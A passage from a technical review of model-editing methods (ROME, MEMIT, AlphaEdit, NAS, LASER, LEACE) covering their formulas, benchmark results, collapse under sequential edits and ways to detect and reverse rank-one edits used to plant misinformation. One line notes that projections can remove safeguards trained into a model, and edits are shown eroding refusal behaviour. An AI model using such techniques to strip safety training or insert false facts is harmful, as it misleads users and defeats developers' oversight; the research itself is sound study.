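$$\Delta k = \frac{E}{1+E}\; r, \qquad E = k^\top C_0^{-1} k$$

In the two-by-two example with $C_0$ equal to the identity, $E$ is 1, and the output for $k$ moves only halfway to its target, to $(0.5, 0.5)$. They call $E$ the editability of a fact. It is high when the key vector points in directions that ordinary text rarely uses. Among 10,000 edits, those with low editability tended to fail and do little harm, while those with high editability tended to succeed but disturbed other answers more. Their method, GEDIT, adjusts the strength of protection for each fact so that all facts have the same editability. When that editability is set to 2, every edit makes two-thirds of the intended change.

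MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, because small changes to many matrices should do less damage than a large change to one. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8, where causal tracing found the strongest role for the MLPs. It first finds the vector that the residual stream should hold after layer 8, then edits the layers in ascending order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and the target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT reruns the model after editing each layer, because the edit changes the inputs to the layers above. In tests on GPT-J, using more layers improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity together, while editing late MLPs or attention matrices worked considerably worse.

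### Projection onto unused directions

In MEMIT, protecting old knowledge always costs some efficacy, and the reverse. AlphaEdit tries to avoid this trade-off. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the key vectors of knowledge to be preserved in a matrix $K_0$ and look for directions that none of them uses, which together form the null space of $K_0$. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto these directions. Then $PK_0 = 0$, so for any change $\Delta$ whatsoever,

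$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

Every preserved output stays exactly as it was. The editor can therefore drop the penalty on old outputs and concentrate on the new facts. With a term that limits the size of the edit and another that protects facts from earlier edits, whose keys are in $K_p$, the solution is

$$\Delta P = R K_1^\top P\,\big(K_p K_p^\top P + K_1 K_1^\top P + I\big)^{-1}$$

In the two-by-two example, $P$ removes the component along $k'$ and turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.64, -0.48)$, the direction of full protection. The program computes $P$ once, from the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ whose eigenvalues are zero, and can reuse it for every later edit.

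Real models have hardly any such directions. For key vectors from Wikipedia in the edited layer of Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues needed all 14,336 dimensions to account for the full variation, and 11,314 to account for 95% of it. Fang and colleagues therefore treat every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero, which is sensible but makes the guarantee approximate.

The guarantee also covers only the edited layers' outputs for the sampled key vectors, and a question about a neighbouring subject may produce a key vector that is not very similar to any of them. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, specificity on CounterFact fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

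### Where the gradients and data remain

Once the editor has $k$, $v$ and $C$, they can compute the weight change with matrix algebra alone. Obtaining these three inputs requires forward passes, text and, in nearly every published version, gradient descent.

The key vector takes the least computation of the formula's inputs. ROME has the target model generate 20 short pieces of text, puts the subject after each one, and averages the resulting vectors at the subject's last token, so that the edit does not depend on one context. This requires forward passes but no gradients or outside text. When Meng, Bau and colleagues used the subject alone, the combined score for efficacy, generalisation and specificity on GPT-2 XL fell only from 89.2 to 86.1. Longer prefixes brought no real gain.

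The value vector is where gradients come in. The editor starts from some vector $z$, substitutes it for the MLP's output at the last subject token, and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\big(o^* \mid x_j + p\big) \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $o^*$ is "Paris", $p$ is the prompt, the $x_j$ are the short prefixes, and $P_z$ is the model's probability with $z$ in place. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, uses the prompt $p'$ "Space Needle is a" to keep the model's description of the Space Needle from changing. Every step needs a backward pass from the output down to the edited layer.

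This search takes most of the time. For 10,000 facts in GPT-J, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues spent 6.54 hours on gradient descent and 0.90 hours on the formula, although running the searches in parallel would shorten the gradient descent. Later methods still use the search. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to a network that is not a transformer, and *AnyEdit++* applies it to each segment of a long text. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings*, restrict the change to two directions but still find those directions by gradient descent.

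An obvious substitute is the vector that the model already uses to represent the word "Paris". Knowledge Neurons, an earlier method from Dai and colleagues, adds scaled word vectors like this one to the outgoing weights of a few units. It uses gradients to choose the units, but not to find the value. In Meng, Bau and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, its efficacy was 28.7%, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model. The choice of units may partly explain this weak result. A more basic reason to expect poor results is that a vector added in the middle of the network has to pass through dozens of further layers before it affects the answer, and Geva and colleagues found almost no match between the values of units in lower layers and the next word.

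In principle, one could also find $v$ using only forward passes. In GPT-2 XL, $v$ has 1,600 entries, so estimating one gradient by changing each entry slightly in turn would take about 1,600 runs of the model per prompt instead of one backward pass. Random search would need fewer runs per step but more steps. The main drawback would therefore be the extra computing time, which might be acceptable for a handful of facts.

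The third input, $C$, is computed from the sample of 100,000 Wikipedia activations, which are key vectors from tokens of every kind. The sample must contain at least as many vectors as the layer has units (6,400 in GPT-2 XL), or $C$ has no inverse. The editor needs to collect the sample only once per layer. AlphaEdit computes its projection from the same kind of sample, so it doesn't reduce the amount of data needed.

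Setting $C$ to the identity gives the unprotected update from the two-by-two example, which still inserts the fact but does nothing to limit the damage to common inputs. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues came close to testing this when they varied $\lambda$, the weight on the statistics. Lowering it raised efficacy and generalisation but reduced specificity and fluency, and the combined score was best at a $\lambda$ of about 10,000. An editor might be able to use the weights themselves, instead of text, to decide what to protect. SPHERE, which Liu and colleagues include in their comparison, protects the main directions of the original weight matrix. However, they ran it on top of an editor that already used Wikipedia statistics, so the comparison can't show how well the weights would do alone.

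### Scores then and now

In the original tests, ROME combined high generalisation with high specificity, which fine-tuning did not. After Meng, Bau and colleagues inserted the false fact that Pierre Curie's field was medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy and astrophysics, much as before the edit. MEMIT then made it possible to insert thousands of facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues also used it to insert true facts. They added the results of the November 2022 US elections to GPT-J with 100% efficacy and 94% generalisation, and raised the model's accuracy on the constellations of 289 stars from 53% to 86%.

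The table shows the main results on CounterFact, with the specificity of the unedited model in brackets.

| Method | Model | Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (2022) | GPT-J | one, then reset | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% (83.0%) |
| MEMIT (2022) | GPT-J | 10,000 together | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% (83.5%) |
| AlphaEdit (2024) | GPT-J | 2,000 in batches | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% (83.1%) |
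| AlphaEdit (2024) | Llama-3-8B | 2,000 in batches | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% (89.5%) |
| MEMIT, in the AlphaEdit tests | Llama-3-8B | 2,000 in batches | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% (89.5%) |

AlphaEdit's advantage depends considerably on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT already reached 98.6% efficacy in the same tests, and AlphaEdit mainly improved specificity, from 63.6% to 75.5%.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the AlphaEdit experiments with the original code and got nearly the same scores on all three measures. However, the edited models wrote less coherent text than the original paper reported, and they could not determine why. AlphaEdit also worked on the newer Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% efficacy and a loss of only 4 points in specificity.

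On Gemma-2-2B, though, efficacy was 45.3%. This model rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the rescaling distorts the edit. On Phi-3, efficacy rose only from 46.4% to 48.9%. That failure is harder to interpret because, in their tests, even the unedited model assigned similar probabilities to "Paris" and "Berlin" where one was correct, which suggests a fault in the test software.

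A bigger problem is that the usual scores are lenient. They count an edit as successful when the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else, and they use the same kind of comparison for neighbouring facts. Park and colleagues instead scored the answer the model ranks first. They kept only facts and neighbouring facts that the unedited model answered correctly, so specificity starts at 100%. Each cell below gives efficacy and then specificity.

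| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 76.2%, 28.2% | 92.0%, 35.8% | 83.0%, 9.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3%, 31.0% | 98.3%, 49.0% | 97.1%, 43.4% |
| SUIT | 99.7%, 74.2% | 98.6%, 64.1% | 99.5%, 74.4% |

By this measure, AlphaEdit changed more than two-thirds of the neighbouring answers in Llama-3-8B. SUIT, the method of Park and colleagues, uses AlphaEdit's formula with different inputs. It finds the directions that the key vectors of 10,000 subjects have in common and removes those directions from the fact's key vector. It also limits the change in the value vector to two directions, one that favours the new answer and one that favours the old.

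The improvement fits the overlap formula well. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit use all the words in Wikipedia to estimate what to protect, but the neighbouring questions are about other subjects. The key vectors of subjects presumably resemble one another more than they resemble those of ordinary words. Statistics on subjects are therefore probably better for estimating what to protect than statistics on text in general, even if part of SUIT's gain comes from the restricted value vector.

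Specificity is also the weak point in the most recent tests. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, one after another, and also counted only the model's first choice. AlphaEdit had 83.7% efficacy and 41.1% generalisation, but correct answers about neighbouring subjects fell from 14.3% to 3.6%. On Llama-3-8B, the same number of edits with AlphaEdit destroyed the model and left efficacy at zero. Adding GEDIT's protection for the most heavily used directions raised efficacy to 77.8%.

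## Side effects of fact edits and of many edits in a row

Fact edits that do little harm individually can ruin a model when many are applied in a row. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which ROME edited GPT-2 XL repeatedly without resetting the model between edits. By the 25th edit, the scores for retaining the inserted facts and for leaving unrelated answers unchanged had both fallen to zero, and GPT-J collapsed in the same way. MEMIT kept both scores at 100% on GPT-J throughout that test, but both MEMIT and AlphaEdit have failed in longer tests.

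### Leakage between similar keys

Each edit also shifts the layer's output for similar key vectors by some fraction of the edit's gap $r$ (the wanted output minus the old one). Suppose this fraction is 1% for a typical pair of facts. If all the gaps point the same way, 100 later edits move an earlier fact's output as far as its own edit did. It takes about 10,000 edits if the gaps point in unrelated directions, because the shifts partly cancel.

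*Can We Continually Edit Language Models?* (Li and Chu, 2024) compared the matrices that MEMIT adds for different facts and found them noticeably similar. Most of each matrix was also unnecessary, since keeping only the largest 20% of its entries did not weaken the edits in Llama-2-7B or GPT-J. When Li and Chu deleted entries at random and scaled up the rest to compensate, the matrices became less similar and the models retained more of their earlier edits.

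Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, try to prevent the overlap before computing the weights. A single-fact update has the form $\Delta_a = r_a u_a^\top$, where $u_a$ depends only on the key vector and the text statistics. The overlap between two updates is therefore

$$\langle \Delta_a, \Delta_b \rangle = (r_a \cdot r_b)(u_a \cdot u_b)$$

and it vanishes if the two gaps are at right angles, however similar the keys are. Some leakage remains, because edit $b$ still adds a little of $r_b$ to the output for fact $a$, but the leaks from many edits no longer add up in one direction.

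Their method, STO, penalizes the sum of the absolute values in $r$ during the gradient search for the value vector. This pushes most entries towards zero and leaves the largest almost unchanged, so two gaps are less likely to have large values in the same entries. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average overlap between gaps fell by more than half, and the search reached its targets almost as well as before.

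With 2,000 facts edited in one batch, exact answers rose from 92.3% with MEMIT to 99.9% with STO. After an unrelated question, the edited model's most likely next token matched the unedited model's in 70.0% of cases with STO, up from 41.9% with MEMIT. On GPT-2 XL, exact answers rose by more, from 75.0% to 87.6%, but agreement with the unedited model rose only from 62.9% to 67.1%. STO's lead over MEMIT on GPT-2 XL grew as the batch increased to 10,000 facts. Chen and colleagues did not test edits made in sequence, so it is unclear how much STO would delay a collapse during sequential editing.

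### How the matrix grows

Leakage alone doesn't explain why models often fail quite suddenly. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, trace this to the norm of the edited matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a rank-one edit without text statistics, they prove that

$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

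The edit replaces only what the matrix does along $k$, so the norm grows exactly when the new value vector is longer than the old output. In the two-by-two example from the previous section, both vectors had length 1, so the unprotected edit left the norm unchanged.

In real models the new vector tends to be longer, and its length depends on the matrix. The gradient search starts from the layer's current output, which earlier edits have already enlarged. If the average squared lengths of the new and old vectors are about $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{old}}$ times $\|W\|^2$, each edit multiplies the squared norm by roughly

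$$1 + \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}}{\|k\|^2}$$

which is exponential growth. If each edit added just 1%, the squared norm would be about 145 times as large after 500 edits. Liu, Zhu and colleagues observed this pattern when they edited Llama-3-8B and GPT-J with MEMIT, and the edits began to fail as the norm rose.

The proposed remedy, NAS, rescales every new value vector to the typical length of such vectors in the unedited model and keeps its direction. It takes one line of code. Across three models and two datasets, NAS raised average efficacy in long runs from 51.9% to 89.3%. It was also the only method tested that showed no clear decline over the full datasets, each with about 20,000 edits.

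NAS solves only part of the problem. On Llama-3-8B, it achieved 98.0% efficacy on CounterFact, but specificity fell from 89.8% before editing to 60.4%. On Qwen2.5-7B, where AlphaEdit already did fairly well, NAS raised efficacy from 84.6% to 90.4% but slightly lowered generalisation.

The direction and size of the accumulated change both matter. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies each. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) links the strongest directions in Llama-3-8B's MLPs to the model's general abilities and finds that repeated edits gradually corrupt these directions.

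### Matching one large batch

Editing all the facts together works much better than editing them one by one. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show that the difference is avoidable. Let $A_0$ be the weighted text statistics that MEMIT uses to protect old outputs. For each new fact, the editor computes

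$$A_{j+1} = A_j + kk^\top, \qquad W_{j+1} = W_j + (v - W_j k)\,k^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

After every step, $W$ is exactly the matrix that one batch containing all the facts so far would have produced. No other matrix does better on MEMIT's objective, which balances storing new facts against preserving old outputs. The editor must find $k$ and $v$ in a saved copy of the original model, because otherwise the damage from earlier edits affects the targets of later ones.

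They also prove limits on how far the norm can grow over $t$ edits. If each edit ignores the previous ones, the limit grows in proportion to $t$. If the formula protects the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, the protection strengthens with every edit, so the $t$-th edit can add only about $1/t$ and the total grows like $\log t$. With the batch-equivalent procedure, the limit is constant. The proofs assume that keys and gaps stay bounded in length. They are compatible with the exponential growth that Liu, Zhu and colleagues found, because that growth occurs when the gaps grow with the matrix.

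The experiments covered GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 10,000 facts inserted one at a time. Methods that ignored earlier edits typically failed within a few hundred edits, while those that protected earlier keys lasted for thousands. Trimming each update after computing it delayed failure by only a few hundred edits. The table shows results for batch-equivalent MEMIT on Qwen3-8B with CounterFact facts.

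| Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

The model kept nearly all of its general knowledge but failed about half of the reworded questions from the start. The procedure has the same flaws as batch editing. The exact equivalence also holds only when the editor changes one layer, or several layers with independent targets, but standard MEMIT computes each layer's edit after changing the layers below.

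Soft recursive least squares, from Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, uses nearly the same step-by-step calculation. Its objective is

$$\min_W\ \sum_{i=1}^{t}\|WK_i - V_i\|^2 + \lambda^2\|W - W_0\|^2 + \mu^2\|WK_0 - V_0\|^2$$

where $K_i$ and $V_i$ hold the keys and targets of edit $i$, and $K_0$ and $V_0$ those of the outputs to preserve. The middle term is the main addition, since it pulls all the weights back towards their original values $W_0$. "Soft" means that neither the new facts nor the old outputs have to hold exactly. The cost of an edit doesn't depend on how many came before. Wang and colleagues report stable editing up to 10,000 facts on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, with better recall of early edits than the methods they compared.

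*BetaEdit* (2026) also finds, over 2,000 edits, that taking earlier keys into account reduces the accumulated change in the weights.

### AlphaEdit beyond 2,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits and extended the test to 10,000. Scores on general tests were stable up to 3,000 edits, as in the original paper. The table gives efficacy on CounterFact.

| Model | No edit | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
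|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

A model that ranks the old and new answers at random passes this test half the time, so a score near 50% is about what chance would produce. Specificity at 5,000 edits was also close to 50% in all four models, which suggests that they no longer distinguished between the answers.

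GPT-J's recovery is hard to believe. The small standard error at 10,000 edits implies that the score covers all 10,000 facts, so the model would have to have regained thousands of facts it had apparently lost. GPT-J also declined only gradually on general tests. A fault in the 5,000-edit run seems more likely to me than a real recovery, but Suresh and Hariharan leave the question open.

The damage to Llama-3-8B is clearer. By 10,000 edits, its F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1 on MMLU and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. XSTest checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B's score on it held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply, so edits to ordinary facts can also affect safety behaviour.

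### Consequences that do not follow

Even one successful edit can make a model's answers inconsistent. Suppose an editor changes Watts Humphrey's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The city where Humphrey works should also change, from Chicago to Cambridge, but the formula doesn't require this, and the search for the value vector tests only whether the model outputs the new employer's name.

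A question about the city has nearly the same key vector, so the edited layer returns the new value vector. The answer then depends on how later layers process that vector and whether other layers still supply "Chicago". A question such as "Who works at MIT?" has a different key vector, so the edit should barely affect the answer. In *MQuAKE* (2023), Zhong, Wu and colleagues tested editors on questions that combine an edited fact with other facts. The edited models recalled the new facts accurately but did very badly on these questions.

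Some related outputs do change. After the edit that moved Pierre Curie into medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text crediting him with the first vaccine. This is probably association, since a vector that makes "medicine" more likely also makes other medical words more likely. It doesn't guarantee that the model's other outputs will correctly reflect what follows from the edit.

Inserting the city as a second edit is not a simple solution, because both facts have almost the same key vector and a single value vector would have to produce both answers. The editor would also have to know all the consequences in advance. Designing a specificity test requires the same knowledge, because a test that counted the move to Cambridge as damage would penalise a correct edit.

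### What the usual tests miss

Measured efficacy is much higher when the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer, as the CrispEdit experiments showed. Chen and colleagues scored the same edited models on this kind of test and on whether the answers they wrote freely matched exactly. Each cell gives the two scores in that order, for 2,000 CounterFact facts edited in one batch.

| Method and model | Original question | Reworded question |
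|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 92.3%, 75.0% | 80.0%, 43.3% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 94.8%, 86.8% | 82.2%, 45.8% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2%, 92.3% | 97.4%, 70.4% |

The difference is largest for rewordings, the test where published scores matter most as evidence that the model has learned a fact and not just a particular sentence. Exact matching is somewhat too strict, but that can hardly explain a drop of more than 36 points.

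Edited models can also write incoherently in longer passages. Suresh and Hariharan saw this in their AlphaEdit tests and attributed part of it to a possible fault in the text-generation code. After they replaced that code, the unedited models' consistency scores (how well a passage about the subject fits the expected facts) came close to the published values, but the edited models still wrote incoherently despite excellent efficacy scores.

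Specificity scores have a similar weakness. Liu, Xu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch, and varied the weight $\lambda$ on protecting old outputs by a factor of 10,000. The usual CounterFact specificity score fell only from 89.7% with the strongest protection to 87.1% with the weakest, while agreement with the unedited model's most likely next token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%.

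On ZsRE, agreement fell from 82.6% to 29.4%, while the usual score rose from 39.4% to 42.9%, which is higher than it was before any edits. A researcher who relied on the usual score would have concluded that weaker protection was harmless.

They then ranked ten editors on both datasets. An editor that protects other knowledge well should do so on both, but the rankings by the usual scores were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.10. Ranking the editors by comparing each edited model with the original gave a correlation of 0.82. By that comparison, AlphaEdit did more damage than MEMIT, although their usual scores were about equal.

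The new measure also has limits, since it covers only the first token of the response and gives a perfect score to an editor that changes nothing. WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory, scored 97.7% for agreement on CounterFact but had an efficacy of only 18.0%.

Any such test also depends on the questions someone thought to include. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids writing questions by adding random noise to the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens, which produces thousands of nearby inputs. It then compares the model's final internal vector for these inputs before and after editing. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-2 XL, efficacy was 99.6%, but the average similarity between these vectors was 67.7 out of 100.

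Adding noisy inputs to the set the editor must preserve helped a little. On Llama-3-8B, specificity on CounterFact rose from 77.2% to 80.0%, but generalisation fell from 91.8% to 90.4%. On GPT-2 XL, similarity rose from 67.7 to 69.5. Some noisy inputs may not correspond to any real text, so preserving them could be partly wasted effort.

### Finding and undoing an edit

A rank-one edit leaves traces in the weights that show what it changed. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied these traces in *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits* as a defence against people who insert misinformation into published models. They used ROME to make thousands of edited copies of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, each with one fact changed.

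Every row of a rank-one update is a multiple of the same row vector. In the two GPT models, more than 80% of the update's rows also pointed in the same direction, so adding the update made the rows of the edited matrix far more alike than those of any unedited layer. This sign of editing was absent in Llama-3-8B, where about half of the update's rows pointed in each direction.

Youssef and colleagues recovered the inserted answer in all three models. They kept the edited matrix fixed and trained one other layer, using 600 edited matrices whose answers they knew. Given five meaningless tokens, the model then produced the answer inserted into a new edited matrix in 97% to 99% of cases. They attribute this partly to the edit making its answer too likely in general, even when the prompt doesn't mention the subject.

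To undo an edit, they removed the components with the largest singular values from the matrix, without using the original weights. The table shows how often the model's next token after the editing prompt went back to what it was before the edit, and how often the model still gave the inserted answer.

| Model | Components deleted | Original output restored | Inserted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
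| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |

In GPT-2 XL, deleting only the strongest component of the edited matrix restored 87% of the outputs, because that component was almost parallel to the ROME update (their cosine similarity was 0.98). The rest of the matrix still contained the original answer, which the edit had overridden but not erased.

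Knowledge from ordinary training doesn't seem to stand out in this way. When Youssef and colleagues deleted between none and 15 of the strongest components from unedited GPT-J, the 16 versions gave an average of 1.37 different continuations of a Wikipedia passage. With an edited matrix, the average was 2.46, even though the passages were unrelated to the edit. One inserted fact can thus account for some of a matrix's strongest components, whereas a learned fact shares the matrix with a great many others. The contrast is weaker in Llama-3-8B. These experiments also do not show whether the same methods would find one edit among thousands, or an edit made by MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

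## Rescaling, projecting and combining existing weights, and searching for such changes

Youssef and colleagues undid fact edits by deleting the strongest components of a matrix, which requires only the matrix itself. Several other edits are just as simple to apply, such as multiplying some weights by a number, removing part of a matrix, or adding the difference between two models' weights. But choosing the number, part or models usually takes labelled examples, earlier training or many trial runs.

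### Scaling and deleting

The simplest edit multiplies a block of weights by a factor, $W' = \alpha W$, and a factor of zero deletes the block. If the block is the second matrix of an MLP, the rule for the layer becomes (leaving out constant terms)

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + \alpha\, m^{l}$$

so the MLP adds less or more to the residual stream on every input. Nothing in the formula helps the editor to choose the block or the factor.

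Salem (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?*, tried such edits on YOLO26n, a network with 2.4 million weights that finds objects in photographs. Its score, mAP, combines how many objects it finds with how accurately it places a box around them. The unedited network scored 42.08% on 1,000 images. Multiplying the weights throughout the network by 0.995 lowered the score by 0.14 points, but multiplying them by 0.95 lowered it by 16.21 points, presumably in part because the factor compounds from layer to layer. In a plain chain of 20 layers, a factor of 0.95 in each would leave 36% of the signal.

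Smaller blocks differed a lot in sensitivity. Raising the weights by 0.5% in the part that names objects increased the score by 0.095 points, while raising them by 1.5% in the part that places the boxes lowered it by 1.2 points. Setting the smallest 1% of weights to zero made almost no difference to the score, and setting 20% to zero lowered it by about half a point. Salem had to test each edit on labelled images to learn its effect.

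### Cutting a matrix to its largest components

As a formula, the singular value decomposition is $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, with the strongest rank-one pieces first. Keeping only the first $k$ pieces leaves

$$W_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

and no other matrix of rank $k$ is closer to $W$. People have long used this to compress networks, and expected to lose a little accuracy. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that it can also improve a model if the editor picks the right matrix. Their method, LASER, cuts down one matrix and leaves the rest of the model alone. On questions about the true facts in CounterFact, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%, while perplexity on the model's training text rose only from 4.8 to 5.0.

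The gains came mostly from MLPs in the later layers, and cutting down early MLPs did harm. Sharma and colleagues searched GPT-J's training data for each fact and found that the gains were largest for facts that appeared rarely. When they ran the model with only the weak pieces of the matrix, it gave wrong answers of the right kind, such as another language when the question was about someone's mother tongue, or very common words such as "the". They suggest that the strong and weak pieces produce different answers and that the full matrix produces a generic compromise. This fits the examples, but it doesn't explain why training would leave the wrong answers in the weak pieces.

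LASER's effect also varies widely between tasks. GPT-J's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5% on guessing a person's gender from a short biography, but went from 19.6% to 19.5% on HotPotQA, a set of harder questions. In the gender task, the average error in the model's probabilities also rose, so some of the accuracy gain may come from removing a bias towards one of the two answers.

Sharma and colleagues describe LASER as needing no additional data. The cut itself needs none, but they chose the matrix, the layer and $k$ by testing candidates on a labelled 20% of each dataset. In *Compress to Impress*, Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) calculated how much testing this search requires. GPT-J has 28 layers with two MLP matrices each, so trying nine levels of reduction on each matrix produces 504 edited models, each of which must be tested on the whole validation set.

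Their own version shortens the search by using gradients. If $G$ is the gradient of the error with respect to $W$, the effect of strengthening one piece is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_i} = u_i^\top G\, v_i$$

They compute this on 100 examples, rank the matrices by it and test only the top few. They favour matrices whose weak pieces have negative values, which is odd because a negative value means that shrinking the piece should raise the error. The ranking may still identify matrices that matter for the task, and the final choice depends on the tests. Together with a finer way of splitting each matrix, this approach made the search 52 times faster on GPT-J and gave an average gain of 9.2 points, compared with 8.2 for LASER.

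### Removing a direction

A projection removes one direction from everything a matrix can output. For a vector $r$ of length 1,

$$W' = (I - rr^\top)\,W, \qquad W'x = Wx - (r \cdot Wx)\, r$$

The new output has no component along $r$ for any input $x$. The change to $W$ is the rank-one update $-r\,(W^\top r)^\top$. In a fact edit, the editor chooses the row vector, and so chooses which inputs the edit affects. Here $W$ and $r$ fix the row vector, so the edit changes every output with a component along $r$. Removing something only in a given context requires an edit whose row vector, or key, is chosen for that context.

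Suppose a layer represents "this text is French" by the direction $(1, 0)$ and "this text is a recipe" by $(0.6, 0.8)$. Removing the French direction turns the recipe vector into $(0, 0.8)$, so even an English recipe loses a fifth of the length of its recipe vector. In general, if the cosine between two directions is $\rho$, removing one leaves $1 - \rho^2$ of the squared length of the other, which is 0.64 here.

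The editor can protect the recipe vector with a slanted projection,

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which sends $(1, 0)$ to zero and leaves $(0.6, 0.8)$ as it was. The price is that $(0, 1)$ becomes $(0.75, 1)$, which is 25% longer. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that any matrix with these two properties must stretch some vector by at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is exactly 1.25 here. If the two directions lie on the same line, no matrix can remove one and keep the other.

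They tested that extreme case in small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. Two features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions. Removing B's direction made B undetectable but raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. Multiplying the weights that produce B's output by 1/17 did not harm A, but it only made B's output smaller. Inputs with B still stood out from the others as clearly as before, so a small output is weak evidence that an edit has removed anything.

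Finding $r$ takes examples. *LEACE* (2023) contains the standard closed-form solution, which rests on a theorem about averages. A linear classifier's average output for a group of vectors equals its output for the group's mean. If the vectors with a concept and the vectors without it have the same mean, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, and the converse also holds. The problem is then to make the means equal while moving the vectors as little as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, the solution reduces to

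$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two group means, $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. Estimating $\delta$ takes labelled examples, and $\Sigma$ takes enough vectors to cover the directions the model uses. Since the formula is linear apart from a constant, an editor can multiply it into the weight matrix that produces $x$.

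The formula has the same structure as ROME's, with $\Sigma$ in place of $C$. The vector $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ gives less weight to directions in which the data vary a lot, so the projection is usually slanted. In the example above, if nearly all the other variation lay along the recipe direction, the formula would come close to the matrix $P$. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the formula reduces to the plain projection when the vectors have mean zero and vary equally and independently in all directions.

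LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose the vectors with a concept lie at $-2$ and $2$ on a line and the vectors without it at $-1$ and $1$. Both groups have mean zero, so LEACE would change nothing, yet their distances from zero distinguish them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score may rank the two groups better than chance. Later methods, which *MANCE* (2026) reviews, also remove nonlinear traces, for example by repeatedly training a nonlinear classifier and moving the vectors towards its decision boundary, but they no longer have a single-step formula. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, though keeping fewer dimensions presumably removes other information too.

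Projections can also remove safeguards that developers have trained into a model.

### Adding and subtracting fine-tuning differences

Weight arithmetic treats the result of earlier training as something to add or subtract:

$$\theta' = \theta + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta)$$

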